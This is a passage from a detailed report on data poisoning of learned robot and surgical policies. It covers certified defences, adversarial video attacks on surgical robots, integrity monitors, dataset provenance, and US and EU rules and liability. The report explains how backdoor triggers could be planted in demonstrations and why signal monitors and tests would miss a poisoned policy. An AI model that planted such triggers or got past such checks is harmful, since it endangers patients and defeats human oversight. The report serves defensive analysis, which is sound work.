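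Robot datasets are far smaller. If 100 demonstrations are split into 50 groups, each policy trains on two on average, and because the rule does not divide them evenly, about seven groups would probably have none. Even the best VLA model in Chand and Villa Floran's tests needed far more than two demonstrations for good results.

Fewer groups would be more practical but tolerate less poison. If seven policies all agree, their majority vote can withstand three added episodes. Splitting Bühler and Schutera's 323 episodes seven ways would give each policy about 46, a normal size for a fine-tuning set. But all seven would have to agree whenever it mattered, and even a policy trained on all the clean episodes succeeded only about half the time. If all seven started from the same pretrained model, poison in the pretraining data would reach all of them, and the certificate would not cover it.

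Voting is slow as well. With one version of the method, playing a Freeway episode with 50 policies took 79 seconds instead of 2.5.

Close votes at critical moments are another weakness. Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by pooling votes from several recent steps. In their example, six policies split 3–3 on the current step, so a single changed vote can decide the action. Over the last seven steps, the same policies favour one action by 36 to 6, and the pooled vote can tolerate two changes. In Breakout, however, pooling four steps reduced the average score from 60 to 15, because the paddle often has to change direction suddenly. A robot that has to close its gripper at the right moment would have a similar problem.

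### Certification by adding noise

In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) used differential privacy instead of splitting the data. Differential privacy is a technique for training on personal data without revealing much about any one person. At each training step, the algorithm picks a random sample of trajectories and calculates how each would change the policy's parameters. It scales down any change that exceeds a fixed limit, averages the changes, and adds random noise. The limit caps how much any one trajectory can contribute, and the noise partly hides that contribution.

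Suppose that an attacker may alter up to r trajectories. The privacy guarantee says that this can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small amount δ. The number ε grows with r and shrinks as the developer adds more noise. If the total reward J lies between 0 and b, it follows that

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(clean) − bδ)

The average reward is the sum, over all reward levels from 0 to the maximum b, of the probability of exceeding that level. Poisoning can reduce each probability only by a limited amount, so the same is true of the average. With b = 100, a clean average of 87, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.5, the average under poisoning is guaranteed to be at least about 53. With ε = 1, this lower bound falls to 32.

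The certificates are called multi-level because they cover poisoning of whole trajectories or single steps, and can guarantee either a single action or the total reward. The bound on total reward also works for continuous actions, which Liu and colleagues demonstrated with 2,000 trajectories from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Adding noise during training lowered the average score from 96.5 to 87.0. The table shows the score that a tighter version of the bound guarantees for two amounts of poison, and the scores measured under two actual attacks.

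| Poisoned trajectories | Guaranteed average score | Score with random rewards | Score with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The measured scores are well above the guarantee, as expected if the guarantee covers the worst case. But both attacks changed only the recorded rewards, so they would not affect behaviour cloning.

Liu and colleagues report that their Freeway policy would keep at least half its reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of this 900-fold difference seems to come from the size of the datasets. Liu and colleagues used 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70, while Wu and colleagues used 121,892 for COPA, so 0.008% is about ten. In a direct comparison of single actions, with similar game scores, Liu and colleagues' noisy policies tolerated an average of 59 changed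 trajectories in Freeway, compared with ten for COPA. In Breakout the averages were almost the same, 7.6 and 6.6. However, Liu and colleagues' method counts a replaced trajectory as one change instead of two.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker changes no more than r trajectories and cannot interfere with training. It applies to the average over many training runs, but a developer deploys one policy, which could be worse than average. Liu and colleagues estimated the average by training 50 policies and testing each ten times, which would take a lot of work on a physical robot.

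Adding noise during training works less well when the dataset is small. With 50 demonstrations instead of 2,000, the developer has to either average fewer of them at each step, which leaves more noise in the result, or use each demonstration more often, which weakens the guarantee.

### Applying the certificates to behaviour cloning

Both proofs should carry over to behaviour cloning, because the voting argument does not depend on rewards and the privacy guarantee depends on the limit and the noise, not on what the policy is learning. But no published work seems to have certified a behaviour-cloned policy against poisoning, or demonstrated either kind of certificate on a physical robot.

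Voting does not work directly for a robot arm, because two policies almost never choose exactly the same joint position. A developer could instead use the median position for each joint. As long as most of the policies are clean, this median stays within the range of positions the clean policies choose. But that range may be wide, and if some policies go left around an obstacle and others go right, the median could steer the arm into it.

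Noisy training avoids this problem, but the bound can be weak. For a robot that succeeds in 90% of runs, ε = 0.5 guarantees a success rate of only about 55%. Developers can measure ordinary success directly, so a guarantee would be most useful for situations that tests miss, especially triggers. The inequality still holds when a trigger is present, but J(clean) then means the success rate of an unpoisoned policy that sees the trigger. That rate may be close to normal when the trigger is a small object at the edge of the table, but it was much lower in Bühler and Schutera's experiment when the trigger was a strange word in the instruction.

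Screening the data before certification can invalidate the certificate. CUPID and Quality over Quantity score demonstrations with a policy trained on the whole dataset, so one poisoned demonstration can affect which others the developer keeps and thereby change the data in several groups. The developer could avoid this by splitting the data first and screening each group separately. With CUPID, every group would then need its own set of test runs.

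## Learned surgical policies and what attacks on them have shown

Poisoning is a particular concern in surgery because training sets are often small and a wrong movement can injure someone. Yet nobody seems to have published an experiment that poisons the training data of a surgical policy, so the concern is an inference from research on other kinds of robot and other kinds of attack.

### Surgeons still operate the robots in hospitals

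The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, reproduces the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* that over 11,000 are installed and that learned policies are not yet in clinical use. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classifies most commercial surgical robots as Level 0, which means no autonomy. Surgeons also remotely controlled the humanoid robot that made headlines in July 2026 for removing a pig's gallbladder, according to Shi (2026) in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*.

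Learned policies operate on phantoms (artificial organs), on animal tissue in the laboratory and, recently, on live animals. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy at Johns Hopkins University for the phase of gallbladder removal in which the robot clips and cuts the duct and artery attached to the gallbladder. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes two networks. One takes the camera images and outputs an instruction, either the next step or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The other turns the images and the instruction into movements.

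The policy completed all 17 steps without human help on each of eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. This is a strong result, but the sample is small. A policy that succeeded 69% of the time would also succeed on all eight in about one experiment out of 20.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which has 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, in which the demonstrator deliberately started from a bad position and corrected it. (ZME Science gives a total of just over 16,000.) To get so many from 34 gallbladders, the demonstrators used clips that did not lock and usually stopped the scissors before they closed. The team later edited the recorded jaw movement so that it ended in a full cut.

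### Policies trained on fewer demonstrations

In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) needed only 120 demonstrations to train a policy for a simpler task. The surgeon points an instrument at a piece of bowel. The robot grasps the bowel, waits for the surgeon to grasp the other end, then pulls it straight and holds it. The policy has a separate small network for each phase. It succeeded in 17 of 20 runs on a phantom, compared with 10 of 20 for the same type of policy without the separate networks. With no further training, it also succeeded in 12 of 15 runs on pig bowel in the laboratory. The team also tested it in live pigs but has not yet published a success rate.

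SmolVLA and π0.5 failed all 20 runs of the same task, but SmolVLA has done better on another surgical task. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an SO-101 arm to catch the loose thread after each stitch, which a human assistant normally does. With 160 demonstrations on a silicone phantom, SmolVLA succeeded in 65% of runs and π0 in 75%. A surgeon sewing with π0 as the assistant completed 92% of the stitches.

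The most advanced trial on live animals appeared in September 2026. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations while removing the appendix from four rabbits. A two-armed robot then removed the appendix from three of four other rabbits. A surgeon had to choose each phase of the operation because the phase-recognition software failed with the camera used in these operations. The same month, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, reported that a robot had controlled the camera throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs. Their system moves only the camera, following explicit rules drawn from expert practice.

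### What an accidental error in the recordings did

Poisoning experiments on physical robots have so far used general-purpose arms. Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI lists backdoor attacks tested in household simulators and on a UR3e arm. But Yee and colleagues measured how a small accidental error in surgical recordings affects a policy.

The first sensor reported the instrument's depth about a third of a second late, while the angles arrived almost immediately, so the recordings paired each image with a slightly outdated depth. Correcting the delay reduced the depth error during movement from 2.7 mm to 1.4 mm. In a simulator, a policy trained on the corrected recordings lifted the appendix in 13 of 16 runs (81%), compared with 3 of 16 (19%) for one trained without the correction. This difference is too large to put down to chance.

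This case shows that an error of a millimetre or two can ruin a surgical step, and a person watching the recordings would probably not notice it. Because the error affected every demonstration, the case does not show how few bad ones would be enough.

Wang and colleagues' set-up would suit a first deliberate test of poisoning. It uses the same arm and model as Bühler and Schutera's poisoning experiment, needs no animals, and its 160 clean demonstrations are public. Researchers could add one, three or ten poisoned episodes and compare the resulting policies with an unpoisoned one.

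### Altered video on the da Vinci Research Kit

Jin and colleagues studied a different attack on surgical policies, in which the attacker alters the video input to an already trained policy. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the robot, and trained three types of policy: π0, ACT (a fairly small network that predicts chunks of actions), and a diffusion policy. An experienced operator recorded 80 demonstrations of debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound, with foam as the tissue, and 100 demonstrations of pushing a needle through an artificial wound.

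The team then ran 620 trials on the physical robot. With unaltered video, the policies succeeded in 43 of 60 runs (72%). Under three methods of attack, they succeeded in 40 of 360 (11%). The paper calls this a 61% reduction, but the success rate fell by 61 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of about 85%. Faint random noise had little effect, with 40 successes in 60 runs. The policies could therefore tolerate slightly degraded images, but they usually failed when the changes were computed to mislead them.

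Half of the attacks were meant to push the instrument in a chosen direction. These attacks also ruined the task, but the push was usually weak and sometimes went the wrong way, so disrupting the task was again much easier than controlling the instrument.

Jin and colleagues call the study theoretical because the attacker had inside knowledge, including the policy's parameters, and could change the video during the operation. However, one attack method still disrupted π0 when the attack was computed from ACT, so an attacker may not always need the exact policy. The two defences they tried, image compression and training on attacked images, helped only partly. Training on attacked images also reduced success without an attack from nine runs in ten to three in ten.

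The study shows that policies trained on 80 to 100 demonstrations can depend heavily on visual details unrelated to the task. All the demonstrations were correct, so this is not evidence about poisoning. A policy like that might learn a trigger easily. It might also fail without any poisoning when it sees an unfamiliar object or the light changes, just as an odd word in the instruction harmed Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned policy.

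### Why a few bad recordings could matter more in surgery

Bühler and Schutera froze their robot arm with three poisoned episodes, 0.9% of the dataset. The table shows what percentage of each surgical dataset three added episodes would be.

| Task | Clean demonstrations | Share of three added episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Debridement (Jin and colleagues) | 80 | 3.6% |
| Suturing (Jin and colleagues) | 100 | 2.9% |
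| Bowel retraction (Mazza and colleagues) | 120 | 2.4% |
| Suture following (Wang and colleagues) | 160 | 1.8% |
| Appendix removal (Yee and colleagues) | 849 | 0.35% |
| Gallbladder clipping and cutting (Hansen and colleagues) | 18,343 | 0.016% |

The gallbladder dataset looks much safer than the others, but less so if an attacker targets only one of its 17 steps. The policy receives an instruction that names the current step, so poisoned demonstrations of one step would compete mainly with the other demonstrations of that step. Each step has about 780 standard demonstrations on average, so three poisoned ones would make up about 0.4% of the step's demonstrations. It is still an open question for robots whether the share or the number of poisoned demonstrations matters.

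Small datasets also make it harder to defend a policy without hurting its performance. When Mazza and colleagues trained their policy on half of the demonstrations, its success rate fell from 85% to 60%, and with a quarter it was 45%. Discarding suspicious demonstrations could therefore lower the success rate substantially, and dividing 120 demonstrations among seven voting policies would leave each with only about 17.

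Mazza and colleagues did use one simple protection, training on the absolute error instead of the squared error, partly to limit the influence of outliers. The absolute error is smallest at the median, so the single bad demonstration that pulled the gripper sideways in the earlier averaging example would have had no effect. A backdoor still works because when the trigger is present, all the matching demonstrations are bad, so their median is bad too.

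The strongest reason for concern is that someone attacking a surgical policy would not need redirection, the harder kind of attack, to cause serious harm. Scissors that close a second too early can cut the wrong structure, and SRT-H's ability to correct itself, which would help after a missed grasp, would not undo the cut. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* describes attacks that changed only one segment of each poisoned demonstration, and closing scissors early would be a similarly small change.

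### Who records the demonstrations

Getting corrupted recordings into a surgical dataset is much harder than getting them into a public collection of hobbyists' recordings. Two research assistants recorded the whole gallbladder dataset, and one of them made 94% of it. A single operator recorded all of Wang and colleagues' demonstrations. An outsider cannot upload three episodes to such a project, so the attacker would have to be one of these people or gain access to the files afterwards.

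Having so few demonstrators also concentrates the risk, because someone who took over the main demonstrator's computer could alter almost any of the gallbladder recordings. Developers may not always know who made their data, either. *SurgVIL* (2026), for example, trains surgical policies on open-source videos.

Hansen and colleagues reviewed every demonstration to confirm that it showed a complete and correct step. They looked for sudden jumps in the instrument's position and closely examined the recordings with the longest and shortest durations and paths. These checks would catch a frozen arm but might miss a small mark in the corner of the image, because they concern the movement.

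Two features of the dataset would make subtler tampering harder to spot. In most cutting demonstrations, the scissors stay open in the video but close in the edited recording of the actions, so a program that checks for mismatches between image and action would have to ignore this one. Also, 28% of the demonstrations begin with a deliberate mistake, so an odd-looking movement is not in itself a sign of tampering.

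### The operating theatre

Attackers also need the trigger to appear during an operation. Theatre staff control who comes in and what lies near the patient. In keyhole surgery, the endoscope shows only the inside of the body, so an object on a nearby table would be out of view. Mazza and colleagues' policy uses only endoscope images. They gave SmolVLA and π0.5 one fixed instruction, which leaves no obvious place for a trigger word.

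An attacker could instead pick a trigger that occurs naturally in some operations. Developers would probably run into a common trigger during testing, while a rare one would not let the attacker choose the patient or the moment. This makes it difficult to target one person, but it is less of an obstacle to an attacker who only wants to cause harm somewhere.

### What a supervising surgeon can stop

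Jin and colleagues informally tested how quickly people notice an attack. Nine students from their laboratory watched recordings of debridement and pressed a key when the robot did something abnormal. Depending on the attack method, they took between 1.8 and 6.3 seconds on average, and the instrument strayed from its normal path by 12 to 43 mm.

Standard demonstrations in the gallbladder dataset last four seconds on average. At that speed, some of the students would have reacted only after the robot had finished the step. A surgeon knows the procedure better and would probably react faster, but the students were expecting something to go wrong, and a surgeon who has watched a policy succeed a hundred times may not be. A backdoor that moves the scissors normally but closes them in the wrong place would also give less warning than an instrument that drifts away.

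Asking for permission before an irreversible action avoids the problem of reaction time. Yee and colleagues' robot could switch on its electrosurgical instrument, which cuts tissue with an electric current, only under five conditions. The policy's signal had to exceed a threshold, the policy had to request the current twice in a row, the instrument's jaws had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator had to release an interlock. A poisoned policy could produce the strong signal, the repeated request and the closed jaws by itself. It could not control the operator's interlock, but the interlock protects the patient only if the operator checks the instrument's position each time.

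Requiring the surgeon's permission works best for separate actions such as a cut or a clip. It is less practical for pulling on tissue, where the harm comes from pulling slightly too far during an action the surgeon has already approved.

### What integrity monitoring catches

A software monitor can react faster than a person. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) tested how well a monitor can detect tampering with the signals inside RAVEN II, an open research robot for surgery that a person operates remotely. They took 1 mm as the largest acceptable error at the instrument's tip, based on earlier work on abdominal surgery. The 1.9 mm error in the averaging example would exceed this limit. Current surgical policies may exceed it even without an attack, since Yee and colleagues' sensors alone had a depth error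 of 1.4 mm.

The monitor compares signals that should agree. A given motor torque should produce a certain movement, and the arm should end up where the controller sent it. Zhang and colleagues added artificial errors to recordings of normal operation at three points in the system. The table gives the smallest error at the instrument's tip at which these comparisons ranked a tampered stretch of the recording more suspicious than a clean one 90% of the time.

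| Signal altered | Smallest detectable error |
|---|---|
| Motor torque | 0.53 mm |
| Joint position reported by the sensors | 0.81 mm |
| Position the controller aims for | 2.85 mm |

Errors in the target position are the hardest to detect because the arm moves to the false target. The target and measured positions differ only briefly, until the arm catches up, and the difference is even smaller when the arm is more accurate.

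A learned detector that read the reported joint positions could pick out a sudden jump of 0.14 mm, but a gradual drift only once it reached 1.3 mm. These figures are based on how well the detector ranks recordings, which is easier than raising useful alarms. The detector makes about 15,850 decisions per hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean nearly 160 false alarms an hour. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the alarm rate in advance, they found no size of error that the detector could reliably catch.

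A poisoned policy would be even harder to detect this way, because it does not tamper with any signal. Suppose it places the scissors 5 mm to the left of the duct and closes them. The policy outputs that position, the controller moves the arm there, the motors apply the right torque, and the sensors correctly report where the arm went. The signals all match, as they would in a proper cut. The monitor might detect a jerky movement that no human operator would make, but a policy trained on human demonstrations can make its wrong movements smoothly.

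Detecting the wrong cut would require checking the anatomy, for instance that the scissors are around a clipped duct before they close. The check would need its own way of recognising the duct, and if it used another network trained on the same recordings, the attacker could have poisoned that network too.

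## Where medical robots get their training data and which rules protect it

Some surgical datasets come almost entirely from one demonstrator, but shared collections now pool recordings from dozens of institutions. Medical device rules in the United States and the European Union apply to the company that sells a robot, but generally not to a laboratory that uploads a recording. Neither set of rules expressly requires the company to trace each demonstration to its source.

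The largest shared collection is Open-H-Embodiment. It combines 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions and contains 125,815 episodes, or 780 hours of video paired with instrument movements (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026). About 64% of the hours come from operations on patients, nearly all performed with CMR Surgical's Versius robot. The rest come from simulators, phantoms, animal tissue and a few live animals.

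### Who could alter a demonstration

Many people handle a demonstration before a robot learns from it. The table lists who could tamper with it at each stage and which record could reveal the change. A file's fingerprint (its cryptographic hash) is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Stage | Who could alter the data | What could reveal it |
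|---|---|---|
| Recording | The operator, or anyone with access to the recording software | A separate log kept by the robot, or a second camera |
| Storage | Anyone with permission to change the files | Fingerprints made at recording and stored elsewhere |
| Annotation | Annotators, or whoever trains the labelling software | The original labels and a log of changes |
| Sharing | The contributor, whoever converts the files, or the host | Fingerprints from before and after conversion |
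| Base model | Its developer, or any contributor to its training data | A list of the exact episodes used |
| Fine-tuning | Staff of the manufacturer or hospital | The same kind of list, and saved copies of the policy |
| Updates | Anyone who can add recordings or release software | A change log, and repeated tests on the old and new policies |

Checking a file's fingerprint cannot reveal that an operator deliberately performed a bad demonstration, because the file accurately records what the operator did. To catch it, someone has to watch the video or compare the movement with other demonstrations.

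Each dataset in Open-H has a description that follows a common template and covers the robot, the collection method, the operator's skill and how the contributor synchronised the video with the movements. This would help an investigator understand a suspicious contribution, but it describes the dataset as a whole, not individual episodes, and the prostate surgery dataset alone has 10,329 of them. Nelson and colleagues present the template and the shared file format as ways to make the data usable, not as protection against tampering.

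Converting the files also complicates fingerprinting. Open-H stores video with lossy compression, which discards some detail, so a fingerprint of the original recording will not match the released file. Lossless conversion can cause the same mismatch. *SurgSync*, a surgical dataset that supplied some of Open-H's recordings, restores every pixel exactly when unpacked, but the image files are not byte-for-byte identical to the originals. Whoever converts a recording would therefore need to log fingerprints of both the original and the converted file. Fingerprints need little storage, since 32 bytes for each of the 125,815 episodes comes to about 4 MB.

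The release a developer used also matters. If the developer records only that a model "trained on Open-H", an investigator can't be sure which episodes were used. The dataset's page, NVIDIA's *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026), lists 750 hours, 120,000 episodes and 33 contributing organisations, all lower than the figures in the paper. Rounding or an earlier release could explain the difference.

### Labels, privacy and honest errors

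Software generated many of the labels for the Versius operations. For gallbladder removal, people labelled 500 minutes of video by hand, and a model trained on those labels annotated the full 80 hours. An attacker who corrupted the hand-made labels could affect the labels on nearly ten times as much video. The model identified the phase of the operation correctly about 65% of the time and the surgeon's gesture 56% of the time, so a few deliberately wrong labels would be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary mistakes.

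The movement data also contains unintentional errors. Surgical robots have a clutch that lets surgeons reposition their hands without moving the instruments, and Nelson and colleagues warn that using it makes parts of some recordings invalid. Like the edited scissor movements in the gallbladder dataset, these errors would make tampering harder to spot.

Privacy protection can make suspected data poisoning harder to investigate. Surgical Robotics Technology's *CMR Surgical Advances Physical AI with NVIDIA* describes CMR Surgical's contribution as anonymised, so anyone who finds a suspicious episode in the public release may be unable to compare it with the hospital's record of the operation. A contributor could solve this by keeping a confidential list that links each public episode to its source.

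### How a small contribution gains influence

NVIDIA and its partners used the Open-H dataset to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action (VLA) model for surgery. They fine-tuned a general-purpose robot model on 601 hours of real surgical recordings. About 500 of those hours come from the Versius robot, so they limited its data to 20% of the training steps to keep it from dominating the training.

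This is sensible for learning, but it gives the smaller contributors much more influence. Their recordings, about 100 hours in total, supply 80% of the training examples instead of 17%. An hour of their data counts about 20 times as much as an hour of Versius data.

An average episode in the collection's SutureBot dataset lasts about 12 seconds. Training ran for 65,000 steps with 1,024 examples each, or 66.6 million in total. If sampling is proportional to recording time, three such episodes supply about 5,200 examples, compared with 1,100 without the limit. In the earlier calculation for a low-cost arm, three poisoned episodes supplied about 11,900 examples in a much shorter run. Nobody has tested whether 5,200 examples would be enough to plant a backdoor in GR00T-H, where the rest of the training data is far more varied than the arm's.

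During training, Nelson and colleagues clip each recorded action at five standard deviations from the average, which incidentally limits the damage from wildly wrong values. Clipping would not change a plausible movement made at the wrong moment.

A hospital or manufacturer would then fine-tune the model for its own robot. Nelson and colleagues recommend freezing the part that processes images and language and training only the part that produces movements. If poisoned data had changed how the frozen part responds to a trigger, fine-tuning on clean data would not undo that change, although the retrained part might learn to respond to it differently.

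Shared pretraining also reduces how much local data a developer needs. With about two hours of suturing demonstrations, GR00T-H had an average success rate of about 47%, matching ACT, the smaller policy used in the da Vinci experiments. With all six hours, GR00T-H reached 73% and ACT reached 50%. Smaller local datasets are easier to inspect by hand, but each bad demonstration has more influence on the policy.

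GR00T-H is still far from clinical use. It completed a whole suture on a phantom in five of 20 attempts, and on pork belly it cut the thread in two or three of ten. Even so, GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases open physical AI models for healthcare robotics* lists Moon Surgical and Rob Surgical, which both contributed to Open-H, among the adopters of NVIDIA's healthcare robotics technology.

### Whether a few hundred samples are enough

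In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, however large the dataset is. They then constructed eight hypothetical attacks on systems such as X-ray software and organ allocation. They ran no experiments, and none of the evidence they tabulate comes from a physical robot.

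They explain the fixed number by noting that training usually goes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures regardless of how much clean data there is. This does not apply to GR00T-H, whose developers fixed the number of training steps instead of the number of passes.

In the language-model experiments discussed earlier, some backdoors needed far more than 500 poisoned examples. Abtahi and colleagues assume 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples in their scenario for a pretrained medical model, well above their headline range.

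The figure of 100 to 500 has little meaning for robots because a sample could be one image or a whole demonstration. The closest evidence in the review comes from simulated reinforcement-learning studies with 150 to 300 poisoned samples among 10,000 to 50,000 episodes. Those attacks manipulated rewards, which behaviour cloning does not use.

The points about access apply better to surgical robotics. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the most likely attacker is an insider who handles data as part of the job, such as a technician or research coordinator. The equivalents there are the operator, the annotator and the person who converts the files. The argument that one corrupted base model could affect many hospitals also applies, since models like GR00T-H are meant for others to build on.

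The estimate that detection would typically take six to 12 months is expert judgement, and it mainly concerns software whose mistakes show up in patient statistics. A surgeon would often immediately notice a robot making a wrong cut. Tracing that cut to a training recording could still take months, because a faulty sensor or an unusual patient would seem a more likely cause.

Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoned medical AI by running several different models and investigating patterns in their disagreements, but acknowledge that nobody has validated the method for this use. It would also need adapting for robots, since two good policies may disagree, for example by grasping the same tissue from different sides.

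### What US rules require

In the United States, the main binding requirements come from a statute and a regulation. The statute is Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it requires a manufacturer seeking authorisation for a "cyber device" to show reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. The definition is broad enough that it would cover a typical surgical robot with software and a network connection. The manufacturer must have plans for dealing with vulnerabilities, secure development processes and an inventory of the device's software components. The inventory might name a base model, but it would not normally list the recordings used to train that model.

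The regulation covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to design, make and correct its products. Since 2 February 2026, it has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to manage risks, control suppliers and keep records. Manufacturers must also review design changes before introducing them, and verify and validate those changes as appropriate. These duties are general, and the standard does not mention poisoned demonstrations.

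The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes non-binding guidance on how to meet such requirements. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that manufacturers work out how someone could attack the device (threat modelling), test its security, and use controls to protect the integrity of code and data. It also covers devices without a network connection and applications to test new devices on patients. The February 2026 version made few substantive changes. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA issued it under the procedure for minor revisions, mainly to match the new quality regulation.

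FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices deals with poisoning more directly, naming it among the threats to such devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected, labelled and managed their data. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that FDA planned to finalise the draft. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) listed both subjects among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. The draft does not appear to have been finalised, and even a final version would only make recommendations.

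FDA covers planned model updates in separate guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can choose to describe future changes when it first applies for authorisation, along with the data, tests and acceptance criteria for each one. After FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but the law firm Ballard Spahr stresses that it must implement them exactly as planned.

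A plan could help protect against poisoning, for example by requiring a second person to approve each new batch of demonstrations. It could also speed up the release of a poisoned update if its tests measure only ordinary performance. In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on testing devices that use generative AI before and after approval, in a discussion paper that creates no new duties (FDA, 2026).

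### What EU rules require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied fully since May 2021 and covers surgical robots. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, information security, verification and validation. They must also specify the security measures needed to run the software, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation does not name data poisoning, but a manufacturer that knows of the risk would almost certainly have to include it in a proper risk assessment.

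The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly names data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. The mention of pretrained components matters for surgical robots, because a manufacturer may fine-tune a base model on clean demonstrations after somebody else has poisoned it.

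These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in devices that need an outside safety assessment, which would include a robot controlled by a learned surgical policy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Another proposal, in December 2025, would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, would not apply to them directly. Article 15's future role for surgical robots depends on the outcome of these proposals.

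Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it prescribes no particular test. Abtahi and colleagues state that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. They are right in this narrow sense, but a manufacturer would still need some evidence that its measures work.

### Provenance, hidden triggers and retraining

The rules cover retraining fairly well, but their coverage of individual demonstrations and hidden triggers is weak.

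| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must the manufacturer trace each demonstration? | No express duty. The draft AI guidance recommends describing the data. | No express duty. The AI Act will require information on the origin of datasets, if it applies. |
| Must it test for hidden triggers? | No express duty. Guidance recommends security testing. | No prescribed test. Article 15 will require suitable measures against poisoning, if it applies. |
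| Must it test again after retraining? | Yes, as appropriate to the change. An authorised update plan can specify the tests. | Yes, as part of controlling design changes. Some changes also need outside approval. |

Repeating the tests will not reveal a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. Suppose the trigger is something that occurs naturally in one operation out of 1,000. A trial with 300 operations would have a 74% chance of never including it. If the trigger is an object that only the attacker would bring, the chance is close to 100%.

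A rule requiring a test for hidden triggers would be hard to satisfy because developers have no reliable test. The best detector for backdoors that redirect a robot worked on unfamiliar tasks only after it had flagged the backdoor once. Tracing demonstrations is much more practical. A manufacturer could list every episode used in training, with its fingerprint, contributor and any later changes. This would not prove that the recordings are safe, but after an incident it would let investigators identify every policy trained on a suspect contribution.

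### Whether existing quality systems are enough

The case for relying on existing rules is that they already make the manufacturer responsible for foreseeable hazards, whatever the cause. Companies use supplier checks, records and controlled changes to deal with contaminated materials and faulty components, and could do the same for training data. General duties also apply to new attacks without new legislation. A regulator that knows about the experiments on robot arms can ask a company how it protects its demonstrations, and refuse authorisation if the answer is poor.

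This works best when the company records its own data, because it can choose the operators, restrict access to the files and review every episode, as was done for the gallbladder dataset. In that case, an extra rule might add paperwork but little protection.

The objection is stronger for shared data. A company that buys a motor can audit the motor's maker and insist on a contract, but it may have no agreement with a laboratory whose recordings it downloaded for free. On its Open-H page, NVIDIA advises developers to make sure the data meets their industry's requirements. That puts the responsibility on the manufacturer, who may not be able to find out what happened to a recording before its release.

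General duties also leave the details to each company. Two companies could both follow ISO 13485, yet one might keep a fingerprint of every episode and the other only the name of the dataset. Existing rules authorize regulators to ask for better records but do not ensure that they will. Guidance recommending episode-level records of shared data would close much of this gap with little extra work, at least for recordings made from now on.

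### Who pays if a patient is injured

In *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) considered a patient injured by a hacked surgical robot when nobody can identify the attacker. They concluded that Danish law could compensate the patient adequately because it focuses on the injury and makes little distinction between an accident and an attack. The patient can sue or use a public compensation scheme, and choosing the scheme can remove the manufacturer from the case. Their examples include altered commands and hijacked controls, where the attacker interferes with the robot itself.

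A new EU product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. An outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A company that builds a free base model into its robot can be liable for a defect in that model. The directive probably does not cover someone who contributes a bad recording, because it does not treat information as a product, but that person could still face other claims or prosecution.

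The directive also helps patients with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Unless national law excludes this defence, the manufacturer may be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The defence might cover a well-hidden trigger, but it would be weaker if the company had never checked fingerprints that would have exposed the altered recordings.
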